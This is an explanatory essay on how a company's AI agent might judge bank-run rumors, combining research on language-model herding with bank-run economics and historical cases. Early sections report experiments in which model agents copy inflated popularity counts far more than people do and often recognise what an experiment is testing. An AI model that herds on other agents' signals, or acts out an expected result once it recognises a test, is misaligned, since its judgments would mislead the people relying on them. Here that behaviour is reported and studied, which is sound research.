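Language models may copy one another more readily than people do. The best evidence comes from *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which reran a well-known experiment called Music Lab. In the original, published in 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people sample and download 48 unfamiliar songs. Only some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers split these participants among eight separate "worlds" with the same songs, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

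The new version used 13 models and 48 newly generated songs, which the agents read as titles and lyrics. Each agent had a short persona with an age, a country and favorite kinds of music. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing how many recommendations each song already had. In eight separate worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw these counts, with the titles in random order ("weak influence"). In eight more worlds of the same size, the most recommended songs also topped the list ("strong influence"). That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

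Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world departed from the independent choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) )

Here p(i) is song i's share of the recommendations in a world with counts, q(i) is its share when agents chose independently, and the sum runs over all 48 songs. D is zero if the shares are the same. Under weak influence, D was on average about nine times as high for the models as for the people in the original experiment, and under strong influence it was four times as high.

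These multiples sound larger than they are. With two songs, moving from an even split to 60–40 gives a divergence of 0.02 (using natural logarithms), and moving to 90–10 gives 0.37, 18 times as much. A model with nine times the divergence is therefore not necessarily nine times as likely to follow the crowd.

Models that don't reason at length before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as those that do under weak influence, and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did. In its strong-influence worlds, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the songs' later shares almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998), while the songs' independent appeal hardly predicted them (0.118). Models that scored higher on a general capability index were less susceptible, and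 the researchers expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this one to fall as models improve.

However, more capable models did not reliably correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, choices matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Early accidents tended to last, at least over 720 agents.

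The comparison with people is loose. People listened to music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations, and the researchers treat the human figures only as a rough benchmark. Choosing a song also has no correct answer. An agent recommending songs to others may sensibly take popularity as a sign of what they like, whereas a bank's fundamentals don't depend on popular opinion. The experiment is good evidence that these models respond strongly to counts that earlier copying has inflated, but it doesn't measure how strongly they would respond to forty withdrawals from a bank.

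### Is the herding an artifact?

Earlier reports of herding among language models have not held up well. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) is an audit of 576 simulations in which language models stand in for groups of people. Its name abbreviates six requirements:

- *Profile*: the agents differ from one another.
- *Interaction*: they respond to what other agents actually do.
- *Memory*: they carry information from one round to the next.
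- *Minimal control*: the instructions don't push them toward the expected result.
- *Unawareness*: they can't tell what the experiment is about.
- *Realism*: the researchers compare the outcome with data on people.

About 91% of the work it examined broke at least one of these. When the auditors gave six leading models the instructions from the simulations, the models identified the purpose in 65% of cases.

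The audit also reran a herding experiment by Cho and colleagues. In the original, a model answered a multiple-choice question after reading a line with the number of other agents that had chosen each option. No other agents took part, and the line resembled a textbook conformity experiment. The auditors replaced it with a round-table discussion in which the model had to gather the others' opinions from what they said. The odds of a model changing its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original setup as in the discussion, where the herding disappeared in some configurations.

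Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the Music Lab rerun. Its agents had varied personas, and nobody told them to follow the crowd. Earlier agents had actually produced the counts, and the audit's rules classify influence through a shared environment as interaction. The researchers also compared the results with human data. The design fails the memory requirement because each agent took only one turn, but so did each person in the original experiment.

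The weak point is unawareness. New songs prevent a model from knowing which ones are popular, but it can still recognize one of the most famous experiments in sociology and act out the known result. This matters most for the claim that models herd more than people do. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that only examine how a group of machines behaves, which is what a company needs to know if its agent reads the same chat as other agents.

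The two experiments may also each be right about a different situation. An agent that sees "412 shares" under a post is in much the same position as the agents with the song counts, while an agent reading a conversation in which people give reasons and disagree is closer to the round table. If so, developers could reduce herding by hiding share counts from the agent and showing it what people wrote.

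Training a model simply to resist its peers can make it reject correct reports too. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2026 test of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, in which methods that made models better at resisting wrong peers generally made them worse at accepting correct ones. Reasoning improved both abilities on questions whose answers a model could derive, but the trade-off persisted on other sets, including one of short factual questions. A model also can't determine by reasoning alone whether a particular bank has frozen withdrawals, so it has to find out who has that information.

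### Tracing a message to its origin

The agent should assign one likelihood ratio to each original source, however many messages repeat its claim. It may not be able to identify every source, but several clues help.

The agent should start with the earliest post, because a report that predates the rumor can't be a copy of it. If the rumor began at 9:30, a customer's complaint about a returned wire is stronger evidence at 8:50 than at 11:00, when people are looking for signs of trouble. The earliest post the agent can find may still not be the origin, since the poster may have taken it from a private chat or a deleted message. News articles often name their source, so the agent can trace three headlines back to one agency report. It should also check whether reports are citing each other. A website may report that "customers are describing frozen accounts" based on a group chat, and an hour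 later someone in the chat may post the article as confirmation.

Shared wording suggests copying, and shared mistakes are the best sign of it. Two people who have read the same real notice from the bank will use some of the same words, but they are unlikely to misspell the bank's name the same way or give the same wrong date for its last earnings report. Different wording is much weaker evidence of independence than it used to be, because anyone can have a language model rewrite one message in fifty styles.

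A shared image is often easier to trace than text. Two screenshots with the same clock time, battery level and crop are almost certainly copies of one screenshot. A search for earlier copies may show that the picture comes from another bank or another year, which would make it no evidence about this bank, although the person who posted it may have believed it.

**Direct knowledge** matters more than any of these. For each message, the agent should ask how the author could know. A customer can know that her own wire came back, and a bank employee might know about an internal instruction, but someone who writes "hearing it's all frozen" has told the agent only that other people are talking. If the agent has permission to write to the author, it can ask privately what they saw and when. In the cascade model, this amounts to asking Carla for her clue, which her withdrawal doesn't reveal.

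**Coordinated accounts** can make one person look like a crowd. In the cascade model, manipulation takes the least effort at the beginning, when two or three planted messages can set the direction for everybody else. Warning signs include accounts created the same week, posts seconds apart, and a history of pushing the same claims about other banks. None of these signs is conclusive, since a real freeze would also make hundreds of strangers post within minutes. Even proof of coordination shows only that the posts share an origin, and the story may be true even if the person spreading it profits from a fall in the bank's shares.

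Suppose the agent finds eleven more messages by noon. Seven repeat the original sentence, including its misspelling, so they add nothing. Three carry the same screenshot of a failed transfer, which the agent counts once, with the same likelihood ratio of 2 it gave such a picture earlier. The last is from a supplier's bookkeeper, whom the treasurer knows, saying that the bank returned her wire that morning. The agent gives this a ratio of 5, after allowing for the chance that one outage explains both her wire and the screenshot. The odds of failure are then 60/999 × 2 × 5, which is a probability of about 38%. Without the bookkeeper's message, it would be about 11%. If the agent had instead treated all eleven messages as independent reports, each with a ratio of 60, it would have concluded that failure was virtually certain.

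## How a rumor can cause the failure it predicts

So far, the agent has assumed that messages can reveal the bank's condition but not change it. But depositors who believe a false message may withdraw so much money that a sound bank fails. The agent's 5.7% estimate after the first message is only the probability that the bank was already failing when the message appeared, so the agent still has to add the chance that the message causes a sound bank to fail.

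*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the standard model of how this can happen. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through the model with simple numbers.

### A hundred depositors and a bank with good assets

A hundred people have $1 each. Each can buy an asset that will be worth $2 if held to the end, but only $1 if sold early. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance who. A cautious person would give up part of the $2 to get more than $1 if she is one of the 25.

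A bank can offer her that. It collects the $100, buys the asset, and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. Those who wait share whatever is left. If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank sells $32 of the asset to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, so the other 75 get about $1.81 each. The average payment is $1.68, compared with $1.75 for people who hold the asset themselves. The 7-cent difference works like an insurance premium.

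The same promise exposes the bank to a run, because each early withdrawal takes out $1.28 when the bank has only $1 of assets per depositor. If a share *f* of all depositors withdraws early, each person who waits gets:

2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*)

| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment to each who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

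A patient depositor, meaning one who doesn't need her money early, can still withdraw $1.28 and keep it in a drawer. She is indifferent when waiting also pays $1.28:

2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) = 1.28 × (1 − *f*)

This gives 0.72 = 1.28*f*, so *f* is 56.25%. If she expects more than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw, she should withdraw too.

Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as more people take it. In a bank run, this holds only until withdrawals exhaust the bank, which takes about 78 depositors in Diamond's example. Goldstein and Pauzner note in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* that the incentive to run is strongest at that point. Each additional person in line after that only reduces everyone's chance of being paid.

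The model has two equilibria, which are outcomes where nobody could do better by acting differently, given what everyone else does. If patient depositors all expect only the 25 to withdraw, they wait, because $1.81 is better than $1.28. If they all expect everyone to withdraw, they run, because waiting would pay nothing. In the run, the bank sells everything for $100, pays the first 78 people in line and has 16 cents left for the other 22. Depositors get $1 on average, less than if they had never used a bank, even though the asset would still have doubled in value if the bank had kept it.

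### Why a false message can start a real run

A few nervous customers are not enough to start a run in this model. Diamond points out that a patient depositor who expects 27% of depositors to withdraw will still wait. For a run to start, the share that depositors expect to withdraw has to jump from about 25% to above 56%, which requires something that nearly all of them see and believe the others have seen.

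The event that triggers a run may have no connection with the bank's fundamentals. Diamond and Dybvig suggest a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a gloomy government forecast "or even sunspots" as possible triggers. In economics, a sunspot is any event that affects what people do only because they all see it and expect each other to react. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, note that William Jevons, who brought sunspots into economics in the 19th century, thought they actually affected farming.

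A false message can have the same effect. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story that a bank is doing badly. The story could cause a run even if many readers knew it was inaccurate, because they might expect other readers to act on it. He says large bank lobbies made sense for the same reason. If the line reached the street, passersby might conclude that a run had begun.

So if the agent asks only "Is it true?", it runs together two questions: whether the bank is unsound, and whether other depositors will withdraw. The messages that the agent had collected by noon look quite different depending on which of these it is trying to answer:

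| Evidence | Is the bank unsound? | Will others withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of the original message | Adds nothing | More people have probably seen the claim |
| The bookkeeper's report of a returned wire, if she told only the agent | Fairly strong evidence | Adds little |
| A public denial by the bank | Weak evidence that it is sound | May persuade many people to stay |

The copies that the agent rightly ignored when judging the bank's condition are useful for estimating the claim's audience.

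The two answers combine as follows:

chance of failure = chance the bank is unsound + (chance it is sound × chance that a run brings down a sound bank)

Suppose the chance that the bank is unsound is 5.7%. If the message has reached most of the large depositors, and the agent sees a 10% chance that they would bring down a sound bank, the total is 5.7% + 94.3% × 10%, or about 15%. If hardly anyone outside the chat has seen it and that chance is 0.1%, the total is 5.8%. (The 10% and 0.1% are illustrative. How often sound banks really fail this way is a matter for the historical and experimental evidence.)

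### A freeze can protect those who wait

The rumor in the chat is that the bank has frozen withdrawals. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a credible threat to freeze them prevents a run. If the bank announces beforehand that it will pay only the first 25 people in line, patient depositors who wait are sure to get their $1.81 whatever the others do. They therefore have no reason to run, and the bank never has to freeze withdrawals.

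A promise to freeze withdrawals works perfectly only if the bank knows how many depositors will need cash. If 25 need it one month and 35 the next, a freeze after 25 withdrawals leaves 10 without money they need in the second month. A company with a payroll due on Friday could be among them. Depositors also have to know about the promise and believe it before trouble starts. A freeze that they discover through a rumor may alarm customers of other banks.

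Insured depositors can still withdraw their money, but deposit insurance removes their reason to join a bank run. The company therefore has to consider how other depositors will behave only for its uninsured $500,000.

### Why a strong bank can survive the same rumor

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* objects that regulators can't measure a sunspot or test how well a bank would withstand one. The sunspot account also doesn't explain why some banks are more exposed than others. Economists have addressed this with global games, models in which each person has a different and slightly wrong estimate of the fundamentals.

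*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the idea with an investment decision, and the same payoffs can describe a simple bank. If the bank has a strength score, a depositor's gain from staying rather than withdrawing is that score minus the share of other depositors who withdraw. She should stay whatever the others do if the score is above 1, and withdraw whatever they do if it is below 0. If the score is between 0 and 1 and everyone knows it exactly, both staying and running are equilibria, as in Diamond's example.

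Now suppose that each depositor has her own estimate of the score, with a small error. The argument then goes step by step:

1. Anyone with an estimate below 0 withdraws, whatever she expects of the others.
2. A depositor whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks that about half the others have lower estimates and will withdraw. She would lose about 0.5 or more by staying, so she withdraws too.
3. Someone with an estimate slightly above 0 knows this. She expects nearly half the others to withdraw, so she also withdraws, and the same reasoning applies to the person just above her.
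4. The chain stops at 0.5. A depositor there expects half the others to withdraw, so staying gains her 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The same argument works downward from 1, where a depositor knows that about half the others will certainly stay, and it also stops at 0.5. This leaves only one equilibrium, in which depositors withdraw if their estimate is below 0.5 and stay if it is above. This holds no matter how small the errors are. A bank with a score of 0.6 survives and one with a score of 0.4 suffers a run, even though each depositor at the weaker bank would have gained 0.4 if they had all stayed.

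Goldstein and Pauzner proved a similar result for a version of Diamond and Dybvig's bank whose asset might fail to pay. Depositors run if their private information about the asset is worse than a threshold. Most of these runs are still panics, because depositors withdraw only because they expect others to. But the bank's fundamentals determine whether a panic happens, which would explain why runs tend to follow bad news even when the news alone would not have made the bank fail.

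They also found that a bank becomes more vulnerable as it promises more to people who withdraw early. Diamond's numbers show why. In global games, a depositor right at the threshold treats every possible share of withdrawals as equally likely, here from 25% to 100%. Averaged over that range, waiting pays $0.89 and withdrawing pays $1.24, so she withdraws, even if the asset is certain to double. If the bank had promised only $1.10, waiting would pay $1.37 and withdrawing $1.09, and she would stay. (These averages are illustrative and assume that she cares only about the average payment.)

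For the company's agent, global games imply that the same false rumor is much more dangerous at some banks than at others. If the rumor lowers every depositor's estimate by 0.1, a bank they had estimated at 0.9 is still safe, but one at 0.55 falls below the threshold.

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* also criticizes global games, because the probability of a run they give is only as credible as their assumptions about who receives what information, and with what errors. During a real run, much of the information comes from other depositors, who are reacting to the run itself. In the paper's simulations, where language models played depositors, more connections between a bank's depositors made waves of withdrawals faster and more likely, even though the fundamentals were the same. An agent probably can't work out a bank's exact threshold, but it may be able to find out whether the bank's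 large depositors all talk to each other.

### A group message counts for more than forty private ones

Suppose a stranger privately sends the same warning to each of the forty companies in the chat, and none of them knows that the others have received it. Each message gives its recipient as much evidence about the bank as a single post in the group would. But after a group post, each company also knows that the other 39 have been warned.

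Morris and Shin's 2002 paper measures how much this matters. Each person in its model wants to choose a number close to the truth and also close to what others choose. She has one public report, *y*, which everybody sees, and one private report, *x*, which only she sees. If the two are equally accurate, her best choice is:

(*y* + (1 − *r*) × *x*) / (2 − *r*)

Here *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on matching the others. If *r* is 0, she weights the two reports equally. The public report gets two-thirds of the weight if *r* is 0.5 and 91% if *r* is 0.9.

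For example, let the public report put a bank's strength at 40 out of 100 and a depositor's private report put it at 70. Her best estimate of the truth is 55. She expects the others' private reports to average 55 as well, but they have all seen the 40, so she expects their estimates to average 47.5. She expects them to think that everyone else's estimates average about 44, and with each further step the figure moves closer to 40. With *r* at 0.5, she acts as if the strength were 50, although she believes it is 55. (The two reports are illustrative.)

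Giving public reports extra weight is rational for each person, even though it looks like overreaction to the news. As a result, a mistaken public report can do more damage than an equally mistaken private one. Morris and Shin concluded that more accurate public information can sometimes leave people worse off. In a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2005) argued that their model favors transparency. By their own formula, better public information does harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as public information, with precision measured as one divided by the variance of the errors. Depositors who can't inspect a bank's loans are unlikely to have private information that precise. People have reason to give public reports extra weight whichever side of this dispute is right.

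Public information can also give a bank more than one threshold if it is accurate enough relative to private information, as Morris and Shin show in *Global Games*. Suppose private estimates have a typical error of 0.1 on the strength scale from the last example with a score of 0.5. There is still one threshold if the public estimate has a typical error of 0.2, but there can be more than one if its error is 0.15, even though it is still less accurate than each private estimate. A specific report that everyone trusts can therefore bring back the situation in Diamond's example, where the outcome depends on what depositors expect of each other.

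Few rumors reach everybody at once and in the same form. Chao Gu (2010) studied depositors who each see a sunspot privately and with some error, and found that this makes partial runs possible, in which some depositors panic and others stay. A chat of forty companies may be closer to this case. Everyone in it knows the others have seen the message, but they can only guess how far it has spread among the bank's other customers.

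### Waiting, checking and leaving

Depositors who hear a rumor often wait to act on it while they call the bank and read the news. *Information Acquisition in Rumor Based Bank Runs* (He and Manela, 2012) models this behavior and finds that checking the rumor can cause a run that would not otherwise have happened.

The bank is solvent, meaning its assets are worth more than it owes. At some moment that depositors can't observe, it may become illiquid, meaning it no longer has enough cash to survive a large wave of withdrawals. A rumor that this may have happened then spreads gradually, and a depositor doesn't know whether she is among the first or the last to hear it. She earns interest while her money stays in the bank but loses part of her deposit if the bank fails before she withdraws. She therefore withdraws once her expected loss from staying a moment longer exceeds the interest she would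 earn. If the bank survives, she can put her money back.

Washington Mutual's customers behaved much like this in 2008. They withdrew $9 billion over 20 days in July, and the bank then regained much of its deposit base. In September they withdrew another $15 billion over 15 days, and regulators closed the bank.

Suppose first that depositors can't check the rumor. If they all wait a day longer to withdraw, the bank survives a day longer, so each of them can safely wait another day. This repeats without end, and nobody runs. But if the risk is high enough that they want to withdraw a little earlier, the bank fails earlier, which makes them want to withdraw earlier still, until they all withdraw as soon as they hear the rumor.

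If each depositor can spend a little money to investigate, she may learn that the bank has plenty of cash, learn that it is short, or find nothing conclusive. An inconclusive result doesn't change her view of the bank, but she now knows that some other depositors may have discovered a shortage and withdrawn their money.

Suppose an illiquid bank has enough cash to pay 30 of its 100 depositors, and one in five of those who investigate the rumor discovers the shortage. By the time 50 people have heard the rumor, 10 have withdrawn their money, and 20 more withdrawals will exhaust the bank's cash. If those with inconclusive results wait another day, others discover the shortage while they wait, so the bank survives less than a full day longer. Depositors therefore can't justify waiting indefinitely. Eventually those who haven't discovered the shortage withdraw too, and the bank fails although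 it was solvent.

Checking doesn't make a run certain. He and Manela find that whenever there would be no run without checking, there is an equilibrium in which nobody checks and nobody runs. Some of these cases also have a second equilibrium, in which people check because they fear a run and their checking causes it. If depositors would have withdrawn immediately anyway, checking doesn't change how long the illiquid bank lasts.

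In He and Manela's model, depositors' private discoveries cause the damage even though they are correct. This is almost the opposite of an information cascade, where depositors go wrong because their private clues never reach anyone else. A test payment is a private check of this kind, since it can show whether the bank is paying today but not whether its assets cover its debts. The company still has good reason to make one, because it has $500,000 at stake and its own test hardly affects the bank's chances of survival.

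In this model, depositors also learn from the bank's survival. If the rumor may have been spreading for a long time, a depositor who has just heard it can infer that many others have already had the chance to run. If the bank is still open, it is then more likely to have enough cash. As a result, when a rumor can spread for longer, people investigate less and an illiquid bank survives longer, even though more people may eventually hear the rumor.

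Public information about solvency can calm such a run. In an extension of the model, the bank may also be insolvent, so depositors have good reason to investigate whether its assets cover its debts, and in doing so they inevitably learn something about its cash. If the government publishes the results of a stress test, an official estimate of whether a bank could survive a severe downturn, depositors can learn about solvency without investigating. Fewer of them then discover a cash shortage, and the rest have less reason to fear that others know something they don't. Depositors in the model can identify an insolvent bank with or without the test, so the calming effect doesn't come from making banks look better on average.

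He and Manela find that when there are several solvent banks, publishing small differences in their liquidity can start runs on the slightly weaker ones, so they don't conclude that more disclosure is always better. Their case against private checking also applies only to solvent banks. It is useful for depositors to find out that a bank is insolvent, and someone who has just heard a rumor doesn't know whether her bank is solvent.

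### A rumor that the agent knows is false

Suppose the company's agent knows for certain that its bank is sound and that the message in the chat is false, but expects many other depositors to believe the message. Should it move the money?

In Diamond's example, 25 depositors withdraw whatever happens, so the outcome depends on the 75 patient ones. If 30 of them believe the rumor and run, 55 people withdraw, and those who wait get about $1.32, more than the $1.28 they would get by withdrawing. Someone who knows the truth should therefore stay. If 35 believe it, 60 people withdraw and waiting pays only $1.16, so even those who know the truth should run, and the bank fails. Running becomes the better choice once more than 41.7% of the patient depositors believe the rumor and withdraw.

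The bank could fail even if nobody believed the rumor. If all 75 know that it is false, but each thinks that half of the others believe it, each expects about 62 withdrawals and so withdraws too. The withdrawals they expected then happen, even though they were wrong about what the others believed.

A strong enough bank can survive the withdrawals a rumor causes. On the strength scale, if the agent expects 60% of depositors to withdraw, staying gains 0.2 at a bank with a score of 0.8 and loses 0.1 at a bank with a score of 0.5. So even an agent that knows the rumor is false needs to estimate how many people will act on it and how many withdrawals the bank can survive with any help from the central bank, which these simple examples leave out.

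Convincing one other depositor in private would prevent at most one withdrawal. Diamond writes that to stop a run, a bank has to convince all depositors that the run will stop and that all the others are convinced too. Unlike forty private reassurances, a public demonstration that the bank is paying can do this.

If the agent recommends moving the $500,000, it should give the treasurer the real reason: "The rumor is false, but I expect a run." The treasurer might then ask the bank for a public statement, or plan to bring the money back once the run is over. Neither response would make much sense if the bank were insolvent.

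Suppose a message in the morning falsely says that a bank has already frozen withdrawals, a run follows, and the bank does freeze them at three that afternoon. A researcher who later compared the rumor with the outcome might well count it as accurate.

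## What experiments and real bank runs show

In theory, a false message can bring down a sound bank. The agent's estimate of a 15% chance of failure rested mostly on an invented figure, the 10% chance that frightened depositors would ruin a sound bank. A better figure is hard to get from real failures, because after a run it is hard to tell whether the bank was sound beforehand. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers set the bank's condition themselves.

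### Laboratory banks

Garratt and Keister (2009), in *Bank runs as coordination failures*, had participants choose whether to leave their money in a bank or withdraw it early. Runs were rare when participants knew how many people would need their money early, and frequent when that number was random. In a working-paper version, the researchers forced some randomly chosen participants to withdraw. Garratt reports that runs were then frequent even when the forced withdrawals were unlikely to make the bank fail.

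Participants were also more likely to withdraw if they had several opportunities than if they decided only once. This matters for an agent that reconsiders every ten minutes. For example, if each check carried an independent 1% chance of a mistaken withdrawal, the chance of at least one in an eight-hour day would be 38%.

Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, tested whether an announcement with no information in it can start a run. A computer randomly generated public forecasts that at least, or at most, a certain number of depositors would withdraw. That number was the point at which withdrawing became the better choice. The researchers varied how many depositors had to wait for waiting to pay more than withdrawing. (In Diamond's example from the theory of runs, that share is 43.75%.) They ran each of three versions with six groups:

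- If waiting paid even when few others waited, all six groups soon settled on leaving their money in the bank, whatever the forecasts said.
- If waiting paid only when a large share waited, all six soon settled into runs and ignored the forecasts too.
- With an intermediate share, four groups followed the forecasts throughout. The other two followed them at first and then settled into runs.

So a meaningless message had power only where depositors were unsure what the others would do.

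A rumor can also concern the wrong bank. Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan (2014), in *An experiment on the causes of bank run contagions*, set up two banks with ten depositors each and ran the game for 30 rounds. In every round, five depositors at each bank needed their money at once, and the other five, the patient depositors, could wait. A bank short of cash had to sell investments for either 80% or 20% of their cost. At 20%, those who waited got nothing if even one patient depositor withdrew. At 80%, waiting was still the better choice for a patient depositor unless at least three of the other four withdrew.

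Depositors at the first bank knew which price applied to their bank. Depositors at the second bank saw only how many people had withdrawn from the first. If the two banks always had the same price, those withdrawals were useful evidence about the second bank. But its depositors also reacted, though less strongly, when the prices were unrelated. In that case, a rise in withdrawals at the first bank could start a run at the second, while a fall did less to calm one.

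Brown, Trautmann and Vlahu found contagion only between economically linked banks. Each of their banks had two depositors, and participants played only once, so the design may explain the difference in results. A third experiment, *Panic bank runs* (Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-García, 2018), found that participants withdrew after seeing others do so, even when in theory they should have kept their money in the bank. Participants also overestimated the probability that a run was under way.

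People will therefore sometimes run on a bank without any bad news about it, but these experiments don't show how often they would do so with their own savings. Participants typically play for small sums that the researchers provide, and they might panic sooner with $500,000 at stake or a payroll to meet. On the other hand, the experiments remove inertia because everyone has to make a choice, while most real depositors don't think about their bank on a given day. The simple banks in the experiments also can't borrow from a central bank or raise money from an investor.

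### A joke on a train and a failure next door

Toyokawa Shinkin Bank, a small cooperative bank in Japan, suffered perhaps the best-known run caused by a false rumor. In December 1973, some high school students on a train were discussing a job one of them had been offered there. Another teased her that the job was dangerous, apparently meaning that banks get robbed. She asked a relative whether the bank was dangerous, the relative asked someone else, and within days people were saying it was about to fail.

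Then a shopkeeper who had heard the rumor overheard a customer on the telephone telling someone to withdraw a large sum from the bank. The customer needed the money for business and knew nothing about the rumor, but the shopkeeper took the call as confirmation and warned others. Depositors lined up to withdraw. The bank kept paying, officials vouched for it, and it survived. The police later traced the rumor to the train.

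The shopkeeper's mistake is one that the company's agent could easily make, because companies move large sums for ordinary reasons every day.

A run in the Indian state of Gujarat left much better data. In 2001 a large cooperative bank there failed after a fraud, and depositors then ran on other banks. Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri studied depositor-level records from one of those banks, which had no significant business ties to the failed bank, in *Understanding Bank Runs* (2012). They could see who withdrew and when, the size of each balance, and, from account-opening records, who had introduced each customer to the bank.

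In this run, which the bank survived, depositors were more likely to withdraw if other people in their social network had already done so. Insurance was only partly effective. Depositors with balances above the insurance limit were more likely to run, but some fully insured customers withdrew too. Long-standing customers and those who had borrowed from the bank were more likely to stay. The records don't show what people told each other, so a depositor may have copied a neighbor, or both may have heard the same story at the market.

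### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

The alarming claims about Silicon Valley Bank were largely true. Its customers were mostly technology startups and their investors, and it had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds it planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value. Its equity, the cushion that protects depositors from losses, was about $16 billion. Both figures were public. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured.

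On Wednesday, March 8, the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise more than $2 billion from investors. Some venture capital firms told the startups they had funded to withdraw their money. According to Cyprus Mail, depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, in 24 hours, and by Friday morning they had asked for roughly another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank that day, March 10.

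On Sunday the US government announced that it would protect all the bank's depositors, including the uninsured ones. Those who had waited lost no money, but companies had spent the weekend not knowing whether they could pay their staff, and the issuer of the stablecoin USDC had billions of dollars stuck at the bank. On Thursday, none of them could have counted on a rescue.

Economists who attribute bank runs to panic and those who attribute them to fundamentals can both cite this case. The bonds would have paid in full at maturity, so the bank might have survived if its depositors had kept their money there for years at low interest rates. But its losses were real, and depositors with millions of uninsured dollars had good reason not to wait. The case shows why the company's agent shouldn't dismiss a rumor just because panicked people are spreading it. An agent that had checked the bank's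 accounts would have found strong support for the frightened messages.

### Did Twitter make it worse?

Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, collected 5.4 million tweets about US banks, dating back to January 2020. From March 1 to 14, 2023, the third of banks that people had tweeted about most before the run lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value than the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for uninsured deposits and losses on assets.

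Twitter mattered most at vulnerable banks. Among banks with both large losses and many uninsured deposits, those with the most Twitter activity lost about 30% of their value between March 6 and 14, compared with 15% for those with little. Banks with high prior Twitter exposure also had larger outflows of uninsured deposits over the quarter.

A bank's exposure before the run can't be a reaction to it. But people may tweet more about certain banks, such as those with technology companies as customers, and those banks may have been in more danger for other reasons. Cookson and colleagues therefore also looked at timing. During the run, when people tweeted a lot about a bank over four hours, its shares tended to fall in the next hour, especially if the bank was vulnerable. Share prices also tended to fall between five minutes before a negative tweet and five minutes after it, and the effect was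 about ten times as strong if the tweet's author belonged to the startup community.

Such short windows make it less likely that some other event moved the price, though a news alert could still prompt a tweet and a sale in the same minute. The results also concern mainly share prices, because the researchers had no hourly data on withdrawals, and they don't separate true tweets from false ones. Cookson and colleagues found clear examples of misinformation, but much of the effect may come from accurate news reaching depositors sooner. Traditional media coverage also shaped investors' views of which banks were risky, at least as much as fundamentals did, according to ABA Banking Journal's *New York Fed study examines media role in 2023 bank failures* (2025).

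Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used records of payments between banks to observe withdrawals more directly. They identified 22 banks with outflows large enough to count as runs in March 2023, far more than the two that failed that month. A small number of large depositors accounted for much of the outflow, and banks with weak fundamentals were more likely to suffer runs. Most of the banks replaced the lost deposits by borrowing. An agent that concluded one of these banks was about to fail just because depositors were running on it would usually have been wrong.

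### Do runs kill sound banks?

The largest body of evidence predates US deposit insurance. Correia, Luck and Verner searched 372 million newspaper articles and used language models to extract 3,984 runs on individual US banks between 1863 and 1934 (*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, 2026). They could compare each run on a national bank, meaning one chartered by the federal government, with the bank's earlier accounts. They rated a bank's fundamentals by measures that had predicted past failures, such as retained profits and reliance on expensive borrowing.

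Runs hit about 1.1% of the weakest tenth of banks each year and less than 0.25% of the strongest. What happened next also depended heavily on the bank's condition:

| Type of run on a national bank | Rise in the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| All runs | 38 percentage points |
| Runs on the weakest tenth of banks | 59 points |
| Runs on the strongest tenth | about 10 points |
| Runs caused by misinformation or confusion | 11 points |
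| The same, at the strongest third of banks | 0 points |

The last two rows, which are the most relevant to rumors, are based on 53 runs that newspapers attributed to a specific piece of false information or a misunderstanding. Customers ran on the First National Bank of Minneapolis after newspapers confused it with the First National Bank of Memphis and reported that it had suspended payments. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered to watch a famous boxer deposit money at the Merchants National Bank, and other people mistook the crowd for a run. Some of the banks failed. A false rumor started a run on the First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico, in January 1924, but examiners then rated all its assets as doubtful, and depositors recovered only 29%.

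Correia and colleagues conclude that a run brings down a bank only if its fundamentals are already poor. Their review of the wider literature, *Bank Failures* (2026), supports this. Depositors of failed banks recovered so little that most of the banks that suffered runs were probably insolvent, and examiners who investigated the failures mainly blamed bad assets. Those who think panic causes bank failures could answer that closing a bank and selling its loans quickly also destroys value, which would make the bank look worse afterwards than it was.

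The zero in the table is also uncertain. If, for illustration, a third of the 53 runs (about 18) were at strong banks, a true failure rate of 15% would still produce no failures about one time in 20. Newspapers may also have been more likely to call a rumor false if the bank survived, so cases where a bank failed after a false rumor may be missing from the 53. The 10 points for the strongest banks are biased upward, because published accounts can hide fraud or recent losses and some banks that looked strong were not. Correia and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on how often runs destroy healthy banks.

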